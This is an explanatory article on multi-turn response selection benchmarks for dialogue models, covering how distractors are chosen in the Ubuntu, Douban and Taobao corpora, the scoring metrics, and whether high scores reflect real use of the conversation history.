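# Response selection as a test of dialogue coherence: how wrong candidates are chosen and whether models use the conversation

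## Choosing the next turn of a conversation

In multi-turn response selection, a model reads an unfinished dialogue and picks, from a short list, the message that really came next. Researchers in natural language processing have used the task since the mid-2010s to train and evaluate chatbots. It became popular with *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* by Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), a large collection of technical-support chats. Whether a high score is evidence that a model follows conversations depends mostly on the wrong answers in the list.

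A turn is one message by one speaker. The history is all the turns before the one to choose, and its last turn, to which the response directly replies, is the final turn. Every response on the list is a candidate, and a candidate labeled "wrong" is a distractor. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual construction, in which the true response is whatever the person in the log wrote next and the distractors come from elsewhere in the same collection.

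This section uses one invented example throughout. Ben tells Ana, "I've stopped eating meat, so the steak place is out." Ana suggests, "Then let's try the Thai restaurant by the station on Friday." Ben replies, "Good idea. I finish work at six." Ana asks, "Shall I book for seven o'clock?" Her question is the final turn, and the model must choose Ben's reply from six candidates. The scores in the last column are also invented.

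| | Candidate | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half past would be better, so I can get home and change. | True response | 0.74 |
| B | Have you tried reinstalling the printer driver? | Random turn from another dialogue | 0.02 |
| C | I don't know. | Generic response | 0.31 |
| D | I booked the Thai restaurant for seven people last Friday. | Search of other dialogues for shared words | 0.66 |
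| E | Then let's try the Thai restaurant by the station on Friday. | Copy of a line in the history | 0.58 |
| F | Yes, seven is perfect. I can't wait for the beef curry. | Written to contradict Ben's first turn | 0.81 |

### Scoring the candidates

Scores like these come from rating each candidate separately. The model computes a score g(history, response), usually between 0 and 1, for each candidate, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the language model BERT in this way. BERT reads the history and one candidate as a single text and turns them into a vector x. The score is g = σ(wᵀx + b), where training sets w and b, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Newer language models can rate candidates without special training. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*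 (2025), an answer's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to its text, divided by its length so that long answers don't rank lower just for being long.

The alternative is to put all the candidates into one prompt and ask for the letter of the best. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 language models this way on exam questions. Seeing all the candidates lets a model eliminate them one by one, as a person would. It also lets the model pick the odd one out, which it can't do when each candidate is scored separately. Given only four answer choices and no question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also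 a right answer to the hidden question, the model no longer succeeded.

The most common measure is Rn@k, the share of items in which the true response is among the model's top k of n candidates. In the example, the model ranks F first and the true response, A, second, so the item counts as a failure for R6@1 and a success for R6@2. The other common measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true response. This item contributes 1/2. If the test has two more items, with the true response ranked first in one and fourth in the other, then R6@1 is 1/3, R6@2 is 2/3, and MRR is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

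Random guessing scores 1/n on Rn@1 and k/n on Rn@k. With six candidates, it scores about 17% on R6@1 and about 0.41 on MRR, so an MRR of 0.58 is a weaker result than it sounds.

### Why researchers adopted the task

In a chat log, the message that actually came next serves as the correct answer, so a test set can have many thousands of items without annotators. The alternative, grading replies that the model writes itself, was hard in 2015 because a conversation can continue well in many ways. "Yes please" is a fine answer to Ana, but it shares no words with what Ben wrote. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts word sequences shared with a reference text, would score it zero, and Lowe and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer selection. Scorers trained on human ratings also had problems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019)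 reports a test of one such scorer in which replacing the reply with a dull stock phrase raised the predicted rating in 86.93% of cases.

This argument is weaker now that language models can grade free text tolerably well. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) found in *OpeNLGauge* that ratings from a group of openly available models correlated with human ratings of summaries at 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score. Selection still gives researchers control over the test. They can make the task harder by adding distractors or choosing more confusing ones, and they can see which wrong reply the model chose.

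A randomly drawn distractor can still be an acceptable reply, because a conversation can have many good next turns. Such a distractor is called a false negative. If the draw had produced "Sure, see you there", the answer key would have marked it wrong. In 2016, Lowe and colleagues gave crowd workers items with one true response and four random distractors. The workers picked the true response 66% of the time for film dialogue and 74% for Twitter conversations, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So most random distractors are wrong. The researchers did not establish how many of the errors came from false negatives, and they also pointed to film lines being short, generic and separated from the picture.

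### Three demands, five distractors

*Is this Dialogue Coherent?* (Cervone and Riccardi, 2020) describes coherence as the property that makes a text a logical and consistent whole rather than a random collection of sentences. A coherent reply therefore has to be on topic, answer what was just said, and agree with the earlier turns. Similarly, *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, has a judge model grade relevance to the current utterance separately from consistency with earlier statements.

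Staying on topic is the easiest of these. Cervone and Riccardi had crowd workers rate possible next turns in telephone conversations from 1 (not coherent) to 3 (coherent). True next turns averaged 2.6, later turns from the same conversation 1.8, and turns from other conversations 1.4. Later turns from the same conversation are probably on topic, but their average rating was only about a third of the way from that of turns from other conversations to that of true next turns.

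Each distractor in the example tests some of these demands, but each also has a surface cue that a model could use to pick the right candidate without following the conversation.

- B, the random turn, tests only whether the reply is on topic. Vocabulary settles it, since nobody has mentioned a printer. In *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) there is a quiz version of the same flaw, a question asking for a European country in which none of the random distractors is a place at all.
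- C, the generic response, tests whether the reply answers what was just said. It contradicts nothing and would fit almost any conversation. The cue is familiarity: if the same few stock phrases turn up again and again as distractors, a model can learn to reject them on sight.
- D has plenty of the right words (Thai, restaurant, seven, Friday) and reports an old booking when Ana has asked about a new one. It is on topic and fails to answer her. A program that matches words will fall for it. But if every distractor in a benchmark comes from a word search, the opposite rule wins, and a model can simply prefer the candidate with less overlap.
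- E, the copied line, also fails to answer the question, and Ana was the one who said it. Whang and colleagues found that models of the BERT generation often preferred such a line to the true response, because they were scoring how related the texts were. A plain string comparison gets rid of it.
- F is the only candidate that tests agreement with earlier turns. It is on topic and it answers Ana, arguably better than the true response does. Its weakness is the beef curry, a detail the answer did not need. People who have to plant a contradiction may well leave marks of this kind, and a model could learn the marks without ever checking them against the history.

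With only Ana's question visible, B, D and E still look wrong and C looks weak, which leaves A and F. A model that chose between those two at random would score about 50% on items like this, three times the chance level, without using the first three turns. If F were not a candidate, the model would be right nearly every time.

### Removing part of the input

Removing part of the input and scoring again shows whether the score depends on that part. A candidate-only test removes the whole history, and a final-turn-only test keeps only the last turn of it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to cut every training and test example down to the chosen part, train a new model from scratch on the cut training examples, and test it on the cut test set. If that model does well, the dataset can be answered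 in a way its designers did not intend.

A good candidate-only score does not always mean that the distractors are poor, however. All 12 models that Balepur and colleagues tested beat random guessing from the answer choices alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on grade-school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often did this by inferring the missing question. On the science questions, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when its answer was correct and 9% of the time when its answer was wrong. Someone who read only candidates A to F could likewise work out that two people were fixing a time for dinner.

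A benchmark can still contain shortcuts when a model that sees only the candidates scores poorly on it. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with a code word in each half of the input, where only the two words together revealed the answer. A model given one half could do no better than chance, but a model given both could score perfectly without understanding anything. Word overlap in response selection works the same way, because it depends on both the history and the candidate, so a test that removes the history cannot detect it.

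Researchers also remove input from a finished model without retraining it, to test what that particular model uses. The score may then fall because the input has become unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same kind of network on pictures with the same damage, it reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains only a small part of the first network's drop, and most of it came from the pictures being unlike those it was trained on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this the "out-of-distribution" problem. Deleting turns from a dialogue can also make the input unnatural, by leaving one speaker talking twice in a row or a pronoun with nothing to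 refer to.

Careful experiments try to keep the structure of the conversation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", so that the speakers still alternated, and had the model write its last answer again. Because this also shortened the history, they ran a control that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, so length was not the cause.

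The other caution is that if removing part of a conversation leaves the score unchanged, the model may be ignoring that part, but the item may also not have needed it, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of people talking to chatbots and found that 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own. Models given only the latest exchange often replied as well as they did with the full history, although deleting all the history made replies noticeably worse. These models wrote replies instead of selecting them, but if a selection benchmark is full of similar dialogues, even a model that follows every turn will lose little accuracy when the early ones are removed.

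Editing the history gets around both problems. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did something similar for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They collected examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone, or from a crude word count, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. A model trained on the ordinary flawed data and given both sentences still got roughly three quarters or more of the edited examples right in every direction of change but one, where it got 42%, so it mostly did not rely on the shortcut. In the Ana and Ben example, the edit would make Ben give up seafood instead of meat and say that he must eat before half past seven. Ana's question and all six candidates stay the same, every turn still reads naturally, and the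 right answer changes from A to F. The drawback is the labour, since Srikanth and Rudinger wrote and checked their 600 edits by hand.

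## Random distractors in the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus

Drawing distractors at random is the easiest way to build a selection test, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus made it the usual one. Ubuntu is a free operating system whose users help each other in public chat rooms. Lowe and colleagues extracted 930,000 two-person dialogues, about 100 million words, from the 2004 to 2015 logs of those rooms.

### From chat room to test item

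A busy room can hold 20 conversations at once in one stream of messages, so people start a message with the username of whoever they are answering. The extraction program relied on this habit. It compared the first word of each message with a list of recent usernames, skipping names that are also common English words, such as "the" and "stop". When it found a reply addressed to someone, it took that person's latest message from the previous three minutes as the opening question. It then collected the messages the two users sent each other. If one of them addressed nobody else in that time, it kept that person's unaddressed messages too.

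The researchers merged consecutive messages by one person into a single turn and dropped dialogues of fewer than three turns. They also dropped dialogues of more than five messages if one person had written over 80% of the messages. The remaining dialogues average 7.7 turns. The researchers read some of the program's output and found it plausible, but they did not measure how often the program mixed up conversations. Some "next turns" in the corpus therefore probably answer a message that is not in the history.

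The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus sets aside 2% of its dialogues for testing, cuts each one at a random point and draws the false responses at random from elsewhere in the test set. In one example, the history is about moving hard drives, the true response suggests buying an enclosure and copying over USB, and the false response explains how to list and kill running programs. Anyone who knows that USB enclosures are used with hard drives can solve this item without following who asked what.

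The sampling formula usually cuts the dialogue early, leaving a history of three turns or fewer in more than half of all cases and ten turns or more in only about one in fifteen, even when the dialogue is long enough for more.

### The first scores

The researchers compared three ways of scoring a candidate. One of them, TF-IDF, weights each word in a text by its number of occurrences times log(N/n), where N is the number of dialogues and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count more. It chooses the candidate whose weights are most similar to those of the conversation history.

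The other two are neural networks that process a text word by word, updating an internal state. A plain recurrent network (RNN) tends to lose the early words of a long text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that help the state hold information for longer. Either network turns the history into a vector u and the candidate into a vector v. The score is σ(uᵀMv + b), where training sets the matrix M and the number b. The table gives the results in percent.

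| Method | R2@1 | R10@1 | R10@2 | R10@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| TF-IDF | 65.9 | 41.0 | 54.5 | 70.8 |
| RNN | 76.8 | 40.3 | 54.7 | 81.9 |
| LSTM | 87.8 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 92.6 |

TF-IDF, which counts words and learns nothing about dialogue, ranks the true response first four times as often as chance and narrowly beats the RNN on R10@1. Lowe and colleagues thought the RNN lost because it handles long histories badly, a weakness that the LSTM overcomes. They did not test this by splitting the scores by history length, and it does not fit the results very well, since most of the test histories are short and the RNN beats TF-IDF by 11 points on both R2@1 and R10@5. The two networks also differed in size, with 50 units in the RNN and 200 in the LSTM.

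A more likely reason for the odd pattern is that TF-IDF depends on rare words shared by the history and the response. If the true response repeats a rare word from the history, such as the name of a program, TF-IDF will probably rank it first. If the two share no unusual words, as in the example of the drives and the enclosure, TF-IDF has almost no information for ranking the response. The RNN gets a vaguer signal about more of the items, which helps it rank the true response in the top half of the list but not at the top.

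### What random distractors teach a model

Lowe and colleagues trained the networks on equal numbers of true and random responses. This makes it possible to work out what a perfectly trained model would compute. Write c for a history and r for a reply. Among the true pairs, r follows c with probability p(r|c). Among the random pairs, r turns up with probability p(r), its overall frequency in the corpus, whatever the history is. Since the two kinds of pair are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

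P(true | c, r) = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + p(r)).

The odds of "true" against "random" are then p(r|c) to p(r), so the best possible classifier has

log-odds = log [p(r|c) / p(r)].

In the networks above, this is the input to σ. It is also the best score for ranking ten candidates. The probability that candidate i is the true one is proportional to p(rᵢ|c) times the product of p(rⱼ) over the other nine. Dividing by the product over all ten, which is the same for every candidate, leaves p(rᵢ|c)/p(rᵢ).

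So training on random distractors teaches a model to score a reply by how much more common it is after this history than in the corpus as a whole, not by whether it is a good reply. Ana's question about booking for seven o'clock can illustrate this, using invented frequencies for a corpus of everyday chat.

- "Half past would be better, so I can get home and change" might follow this history once in ten million times and turn up once in a hundred billion replies overall. The ratio is 10,000 and the log-odds are 9.2.
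- "Have you tried reinstalling the printer driver?" might have the same two frequencies the other way round, which gives −9.2.
- "I don't know" might make up 0.5% of replies here and 0.4% of replies anywhere. Its log-odds are 0.2.

In this example, "I don't know" is 50,000 times as likely to come next as what Ben actually wrote, but the best classifier still ranks it far below Ben's message. The classifier ranks each response by the ratio of its probability after this history to its overall probability, and "I don't know" is no more common after this history than after any other. A generic response can therefore be an easy distractor even when it would be an acceptable reply.

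The advantage disappears when the true response is generic. If Ben had just written "OK", his reply would also score near zero. It would still rank above the printer driver response, but below any distractor that fit the topic a little. Nine random draws will often include such a distractor, because everybody in the chat room talks about the same operating system.

Real models only approximate the formula. *Training End-to-End Dialogue Systems with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2017) shows some candidate lists with the probability its LSTM gave each reply. A perfect classifier would give a generic reply about 0.5. The LSTM gave "sure" 0.61 and "ok, ty" 0.14 in one list, and "lol" 0.29 and "Np" 0.06 in two others. In the list with "sure", a user had asked how to move programs between machines automatically. The true response, about doing the job by hand, got only 0.04,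 and the model chose a remark about the login screen, at 0.97. In another list a generic reply, "it's cool", came first, at 0.71. The model failed on all these lists, so they are not typical.

If the distractors come from some other distribution q(r), the ratio becomes p(r|c)/q(r). Nugmanova, Smirnov and colleagues (2018) in effect tested this in *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems*, using 25,000 Russian customer-support dialogues. Greetings, "yes" and "no" are so common in these dialogues that random draws return them repeatedly. The researchers trained one model on ordinary random distractors and a second on distractors drawn uniformly from the distinct replies. Because q(r) is constant for the second model, it should rank by p(r|c) alone and so overrate common replies.

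Each of the two models beat the other on the test that used the kind of distractor it had trained on. On the test with ordinary random distractors, the model trained on them had an R10@1 of 57%, and the other had 45%. On the test with distractors drawn evenly from all distinct replies, the model trained on those had 69%, and the other had 61%.

The 12-point gap on the ordinary test is weak evidence of which model converses better. When each model picked three replies from the whole training set for each of 400 real questions, human raters found a correct reply for 24% of questions with the first model and 23% with the second. When raters counted any reply that a non-expert might take for correct, the second model was ahead, 45% to 40%. Generic replies can also be hard distractors when people choose them deliberately, because q(r) then no longer equals their natural frequency.

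### How far topic alone can go

Suppose that a model recognizes the topic of any message perfectly and nothing else about it. If the corpus has T equally common topics, each random distractor shares the topic of the history with probability p = 1/T. The model throws out the off-topic candidates and guesses among the rest, so if k of the nine distractors are on topic, it is right with probability 1/(k+1). Averaging over k gives

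R10@1 = Σ C(9,k) pᵏ (1−p)⁹⁻ᵏ / (k+1) = (1 − (1−p)¹⁰) / (10p),

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from nine. The second step uses the identity C(9,k)/(k+1) = C(10,k+1)/10.

This model scores 95.6% with 100 topics, 65.1% with ten, and 10% with one, which is chance level.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many topics a given score implies. A perfect topic matcher would match the LSTM's 60.4% in a corpus with eight or nine topics. For it to reach 91.8%, about the best score reported on the first version of the Ubuntu corpus, the corpus would need about 52. Support questions about an operating system surely divide into that many subjects, such as wireless cards, sound, disk partitions, printers and graphics drivers. In practice some subjects are much more common than others, so a random distractor is more likely to share the topic, and the matcher would have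 to split the corpus more finely to get the same score.

A model that matches topics and a model that follows every turn would both get a high R10@1 against random distractors, so a high score does not show which kind a given model is.

### People on the same task

In a 2016 study, Lowe and colleagues suggested that random distractors should be harder when the subject is narrow than in open chat, because there are fewer topics to tell apart. They gave the test to 145 paid workers from a crowdsourcing site and to eight volunteers from the researchers' computer science department, the "lab experts", who knew the technical vocabulary. Each person answered 30 or 40 of the five-candidate items, with histories of at most six turns. The LSTM of 2015 answered the same kind of item. The table shows how often the people and the LSTM put the true response first, in percent.

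| | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 65.9 | 74.1 | 52.9 |
| Lab experts | 69.7 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| LSTM | 50.6 | 66.9 | 66.2 |

The Ubuntu figure for paid workers covers the 135 who did not claim to know the system. The ten who did scored 52.0%, so their claims of expertise were unreliable.

Ubuntu was the hardest of the three corpora only for outsiders. The lab experts and the LSTM did nearly as well on it as on Twitter. Someone who knows the commands sees dozens of topics in a chat room where a newcomer sees only Ubuntu. T in the formula therefore depends on the reader as well as on the corpus.

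The paid workers were mostly fluent English speakers and can follow a conversation as well as anyone, yet they scored 13 points below an LSTM on Ubuntu. The LSTM had been trained on hundreds of thousands of support chats, which the workers had not read. The lab experts beat the paid workers by 4 points on film dialogue, 14 on Twitter and 31 on Ubuntu. Part of their lead is probably effort, since they took about 50% longer, but most of the extra lead on Ubuntu must come from knowing which technical words belong together. With only eight experts, the estimate is rough (the 95% interval on their Ubuntu score is 8 points either way), but the gap is much larger than that.

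The LSTM and the lab experts both did worst on film dialogue. This fits both the remark by Lowe and colleagues about short, generic film lines and the log-odds formula. If the true response is a line like "What?", its ratio is close to 1, so the classifier has no good reason to rank it first.

### Version 2 and a cue in the distractors

A bug in the original corpus made some items easier than they should have been. According to the notes to *ubuntu ranking dataset creator*, the program that builds a second version, the false responses in the validation and test sets were shorter on average than the true ones. This is a candidate-only cue, because a program that always picked the longest candidate would beat guessing without using the conversation history. The notes warn that some models could have exploited the difference but do not give its size. They describe the bug only in the validation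 and test sets, so a model would not have learned the cue in training, though one that already tended to choose long replies would still have benefited.

Version 2 fixes the bug and also splits the data by date, so that models train on conversations up to April 2012 and are tested on conversations from August to December of that year. It picks the length of the history uniformly between two turns and the longest possible, which makes histories longer on average. It marks the end of each message as well as each turn, and it leaves names and web addresses as the users typed them.

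On version 2, R10@1 rose to 48.8% for TF-IDF but fell to 37.9% for the RNN and 55.2% for the LSTM. Version 2's creators caution against comparing scores across the two versions because so much changed at once. Longer histories give TF-IDF more words to match, which may explain its gain. The RNN's drop fits the idea that long histories hurt it, but the LSTM, which should have handled them, dropped by more.

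*Sentence Pair Scoring* (Baudiš, Pichl and colleagues, 2016) reports results on version 2 for a model that ignores word order. The model represented each text by the average of its word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a neural network. Averaging destroys all information about who spoke, in what order, and what was a question. The model still reached an R10@1 of 47.2%, averaged over 16 training runs that hardly differed. The best network in the same comparison, which read words in order, reached 67.2%. So a model could get about 47 of those 67 points without following the conversation. The other 20 needed word order, though some of that gain may come from recognizing phrases rather than keeping track of turns.

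Two groups have also examined a model's mistakes on this version by hand. In the 2017 study, three graduate students who knew Ubuntu rated 100 random LSTM errors. They judged 19 of the items impossible, either because the true response had nothing to do with the history or because it was very short and generic. In 14 of the 100 cases, they thought the model's choice suited the history better than the true response. Shekhar, Negi and Mahoor (2021), in *A Bi-Encoder LSTM Model For Learning Unstructured Dialogs*, repeated the exercise with a slightly better model that scored 56.0%. Again, 19 of 100 errors were on impossible items, and the model's choice was the better reply in 23.

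These figures suggest a rough ceiling of about 91 or 92% for a model with perfect understanding. The LSTM failed on 44.8% of items, so the impossible items it got wrong make up about 8.5% of the whole test, and Shekhar and colleagues' figures give nearly the same share. Samples of 100 are small, so the real share of impossible items could be as low as 5% or as high as 12%. At least some of them presumably exist because the extraction program could attach a message to the wrong conversation.

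In the 2017 analysis, the graders also found 20 errors that came from ignoring whose turn it was, such as giving the person asking for help a line that belonged to the helper. Shekhar and colleagues put 45% of their model's errors in the corresponding category, though they gave each error only one label while the earlier study allowed several. Both models still ranked the true response first more than half the time.

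### Scores since 2015

Most later work stayed with version 1. *Small Changes Make Big Differences* (2021) describes the usual set-up, a copy of the corpus in which placeholders replace numbers, web addresses and system paths. Each true response is paired with false responses chosen at random from other dialogues, one in training and nine in the test. The length cue may have helped some of the models that used version 1, and their scores are not comparable with those on version 2.

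In the results table in *Dial-MAE* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023), R10@1 rises steadily over time. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, got 0.549 in 2015. Networks that match the candidate against each earlier turn separately got 0.726 in 2017 and 0.800 in 2019. The first use of BERT got 0.855 in 2020, and a later model by Whang and colleagues got 0.875. Scores passed 0.91 in 2021, and Su and colleagues' model got 0.918, the highest in the table. All the models from 2020 on are small by current standards, and the table has no results for the large chat models that came later.

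Top scores have been nearly flat since 2021, and the best is close to the rough ceiling calculated above, if version 1 has about as many impossible items as version 2. Further gains on this test might then reflect little more than better guessing on noisy items.

The design of the best models also suggests that the test does not require much detailed comparison between a candidate and the conversation. Dial-MAE encodes the whole history as one vector before it processes any candidate, encodes each candidate as another vector, and scores the candidate by the dot product of the two. It therefore cannot check a candidate against a particular turn, yet it does at least as well as models that process the history and candidate together and so can make that check. This evidence is only suggestive, because one vector can hold much more than a topic.

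A training experiment also suggests that the order of earlier turns matters little for choosing the response on Ubuntu. In *Two-Level Supervised Contrastive Learning for Response Selection in Multi-Turn Dialogue*, Zhang, Xu and Huang (2022) altered copies of dialogues, either by swapping two turns of the history (never the final turn) or by scrambling the words within one turn. They then trained BERT to represent each altered copy almost as it represented the original. If the order of the earlier turns mattered much, this should have lowered the score, but with either alteration R10@1 rose from 0.907 to 0.910. The model also trained on intact dialogues, so it could still use the order where that helped. Models scoring at this level could still choose a line copied from the history, as Whang and colleagues had found.

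Random distractors are still in use on this corpus. Mehndiratta and Asawa (2025), in *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, pair each true response with one, two or five random ones. Their method finds the features that neighbouring turns have most in common and picks the candidate most similar to them. They take the gains as evidence of a "stronger understanding of contextual information". But these shared features probably reflect mainly the topic, and random distractors reward topic matching. Mehndiratta and Asawa used random distractors again in *A Multi-view Discourse Framework for Integrating Semantic and Syntactic Features* (2025).

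Lowe and colleagues had already proposed in 2015 to replace the randomly drawn false responses with ones similar to the true response, so that a model could no longer succeed by picking the reply that shares the most words with the history. The choice of distractors can affect scores greatly. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 0.910 on Ubuntu but 0.367 on Douban, a collection of Chinese social-media conversations whose test candidates come from a search engine.

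## Distractors found by search and checked by people

A search engine can find distractors on the same topic as the conversation, so that recognizing the topic is no longer enough to identify the correct reply. *Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) used a search engine to find candidates for the test set of the Douban Conversation Corpus, which holds 1.1 million Chinese two-person dialogues. Because a search also returns good replies, people labeled every candidate.

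### Building the Douban test set

The test imitates a chatbot that retrieves existing replies instead of writing new ones. The researchers indexed 15 million posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. For each of 1,000 test dialogues, they searched this index using the final turn plus the five words with the highest TF-IDF weights in the earlier turns, and kept ten replies. Three people judged whether each reply could naturally follow the whole conversation, and the majority decided the label.

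The ten candidates do not include what the person in the dialogue actually wrote next. All of them, both acceptable and wrong, come from Weibo, so a model cannot find the acceptable ones by learning to recognize where a response came from. It could do so if the true response came from the log and the distractors came from a search.

Lists built this way can have no right answer or several. The search found an acceptable reply for only 667 of the 1,000 dialogues, and the researchers dropped the rest. This raised the average number of acceptable replies per list of ten from 1.18 to about 1.8.

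The labels are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ) = 0.41, where P is how often two labelers agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. With about 12% of replies acceptable, Pₑ is 0.79, so the labelers agreed on about 88% of replies, mostly bad ones. When one labeler accepted a reply, a second accepted it only about half the time (0.12 + 0.41 × 0.88 = 0.48).

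### Scoring a list with several right answers

When a list can contain several acceptable candidates, Rn@k is the share of them that the model puts in its top k, averaged over items. If three of ten candidates are acceptable, R10@1 cannot exceed 1/3 even when the model's first choice is right. Wu and colleagues therefore also report P@1, the share of items in which the first choice is acceptable, and mean average precision (MAP).

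Each acceptable candidate in a ranked list has a precision, which is the number of acceptable candidates down to and including its rank, divided by that rank. The list's average precision is the mean of these values. If the acceptable candidates are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, it is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. MAP is the mean of average precision over all lists. When each list has one acceptable candidate, MAP equals MRR.

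The table compares scores on Douban with those on the first version of the Ubuntu corpus. SMN, Wu and colleagues' own network, compares the candidate with each turn separately and combines the results in order. The LSTM is stronger than the 2015 version.

| Method | Ubuntu R10@1 | Douban R10@1 | Douban P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.18 |
| TF-IDF | 0.410 | 0.096 | 0.180 |
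| LSTM | 0.638 | 0.187 | 0.320 |
| SMN | 0.726 | 0.233 | 0.397 |
| Whang and colleagues' best BERT model | 0.875 | 0.318 | 0.499 |

On Douban, TF-IDF does no better than guessing, which is what the test's designers would want. A search engine has already picked the candidates for relevance, so counting the words they share with the conversation doesn't help identify the correct responses.

### Why the Douban scores are so low

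A good part of the gap between 0.318 on Douban and 0.875 on Ubuntu has causes other than Douban's difficulty. One is the cap on R10@1. Dividing Whang and colleagues' R10@1 of 0.318 by their P@1 of 0.499 gives 0.64, the average credit their model received for a correct first choice. A perfect model would score about that, or slightly more, because lists with many acceptable replies are easier to get right but give less credit. The highest possible R10@1 on Douban is therefore closer to two thirds than to 1, so P@1 is fairer to compare with the Ubuntu score. P@1 has changed very little in later work. The best model in *Small Changes Make Big Differences* reached 0.886 on Ubuntu and a P@1 of 0.500 on Douban.

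The two corpora also differ in language and subject, and the Douban labels are noisier. Wu and colleagues checked only the test set by hand. In training, each history comes with its real next message and one random reply from another dialogue, so models train on a different task from the one they are tested on. Random distractors teach a model to favor replies that are much more common after a given history than elsewhere, and nearly every reply a search engine returns fits that description.

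Wu and colleagues give an example in which someone asks about a drum class and then asks whether the first lesson is free. "What lessons do you want?" is a typical reply in a conversation about lessons, so a model that only judges whether a reply suits the topic will rate it highly. The reply is wrong only because an earlier turn established that the lessons are for drums, and random distractors almost never require a model to check for this kind of conflict.

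Better training data helps somewhat. In *Learning Matching Models with Weak Supervision for Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018) retrained SMN on candidates found by search, using a second network to estimate how well each one fitted. P@1 rose from 0.393 to 0.421, which is still far from a good score. With random candidates and the same estimates, P@1 was 0.377, so the gain came from the searched candidates.

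The 2016 study gives some evidence of how much these models needed the history. It ran a simpler network on the whole conversation, then on only the final turn plus the five keywords. With the shorter input, R10@1 fell from 0.656 to 0.368 on Ubuntu but only from 0.203 to 0.179 on Douban. On Ubuntu, the extra turns may mostly have helped the network recognize the topic, an advantage that mostly disappears on Douban, where every candidate is roughly on topic. SMN's scores on Douban improved as it saw more turns and leveled off at about ten, so it did make some use of earlier turns.

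SMN could not detect contradictions. In one Douban dialogue, a speaker refuses to buy some running shoes because they are fake, and the other asks whether that is the only reason. SMN gave a high score to a reply that begins "It is not a fake". Searches sometimes find distractors that test agreement with earlier turns, but only by chance.

### What happens without the labelers

*Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation* (2018) introduced a corpus of chats between customers and staff on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Candidates were found with the same kind of search query as for Douban, but the real next message was added to the list and every search result was counted as wrong without being checked.

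Feng, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Matching Model with Co-teaching for Multi-turn Response Selection*, had three regular Taobao users judge all 10,000 test pairs. The judges found an average of 2.5 of the ten candidates acceptable, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. At least one in six distractors was therefore an acceptable response labelled as wrong.

Suppose a model can perfectly tell acceptable replies from unacceptable ones but cannot know which acceptable reply the shop assistant wrote. If one distractor in six is a false negative, the topic matcher formula from the Ubuntu section gives this model a score of about 50%.

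Whang and colleagues' best model scored 76.2% on the original labels, above the ceiling implied by the false negatives. Some of the excess may be legitimate, because the real reply can be the best of several acceptable ones, and because false negatives may be concentrated in a few lists, which would raise the ceiling. But the training distractors came from the same kind of search, so the model may also have learned to recognize search results. Unchecked distractors can therefore make a model that understands the conversation score lower than one that has learned to recognize search results.

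Checking the labels also changes which choices count as mistakes. SMN ranked the real reply first in 45.3% of items under the original labels. When Feng, Tao and colleagues trained the same kind of network and scored it with the new labels, its first choice was acceptable in 59.8% of items. Chance accuracy also rose, from 10% to 25%, but many of the choices previously counted as errors were evidently good replies.

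### Searching with the true response

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, searched for distractors using the true response as the query instead of the conversation. They wanted a quick first test for chatbots that write their own replies, assuming that a system able to write a good reply can also recognize one. Each item uses the first three turns of an everyday English dialogue as the history and the fourth as the true response. For each item, they took ten lines similar to the true response from a collection of film and television subtitles, some by word search and some by comparing vectors that represent whole sentences.

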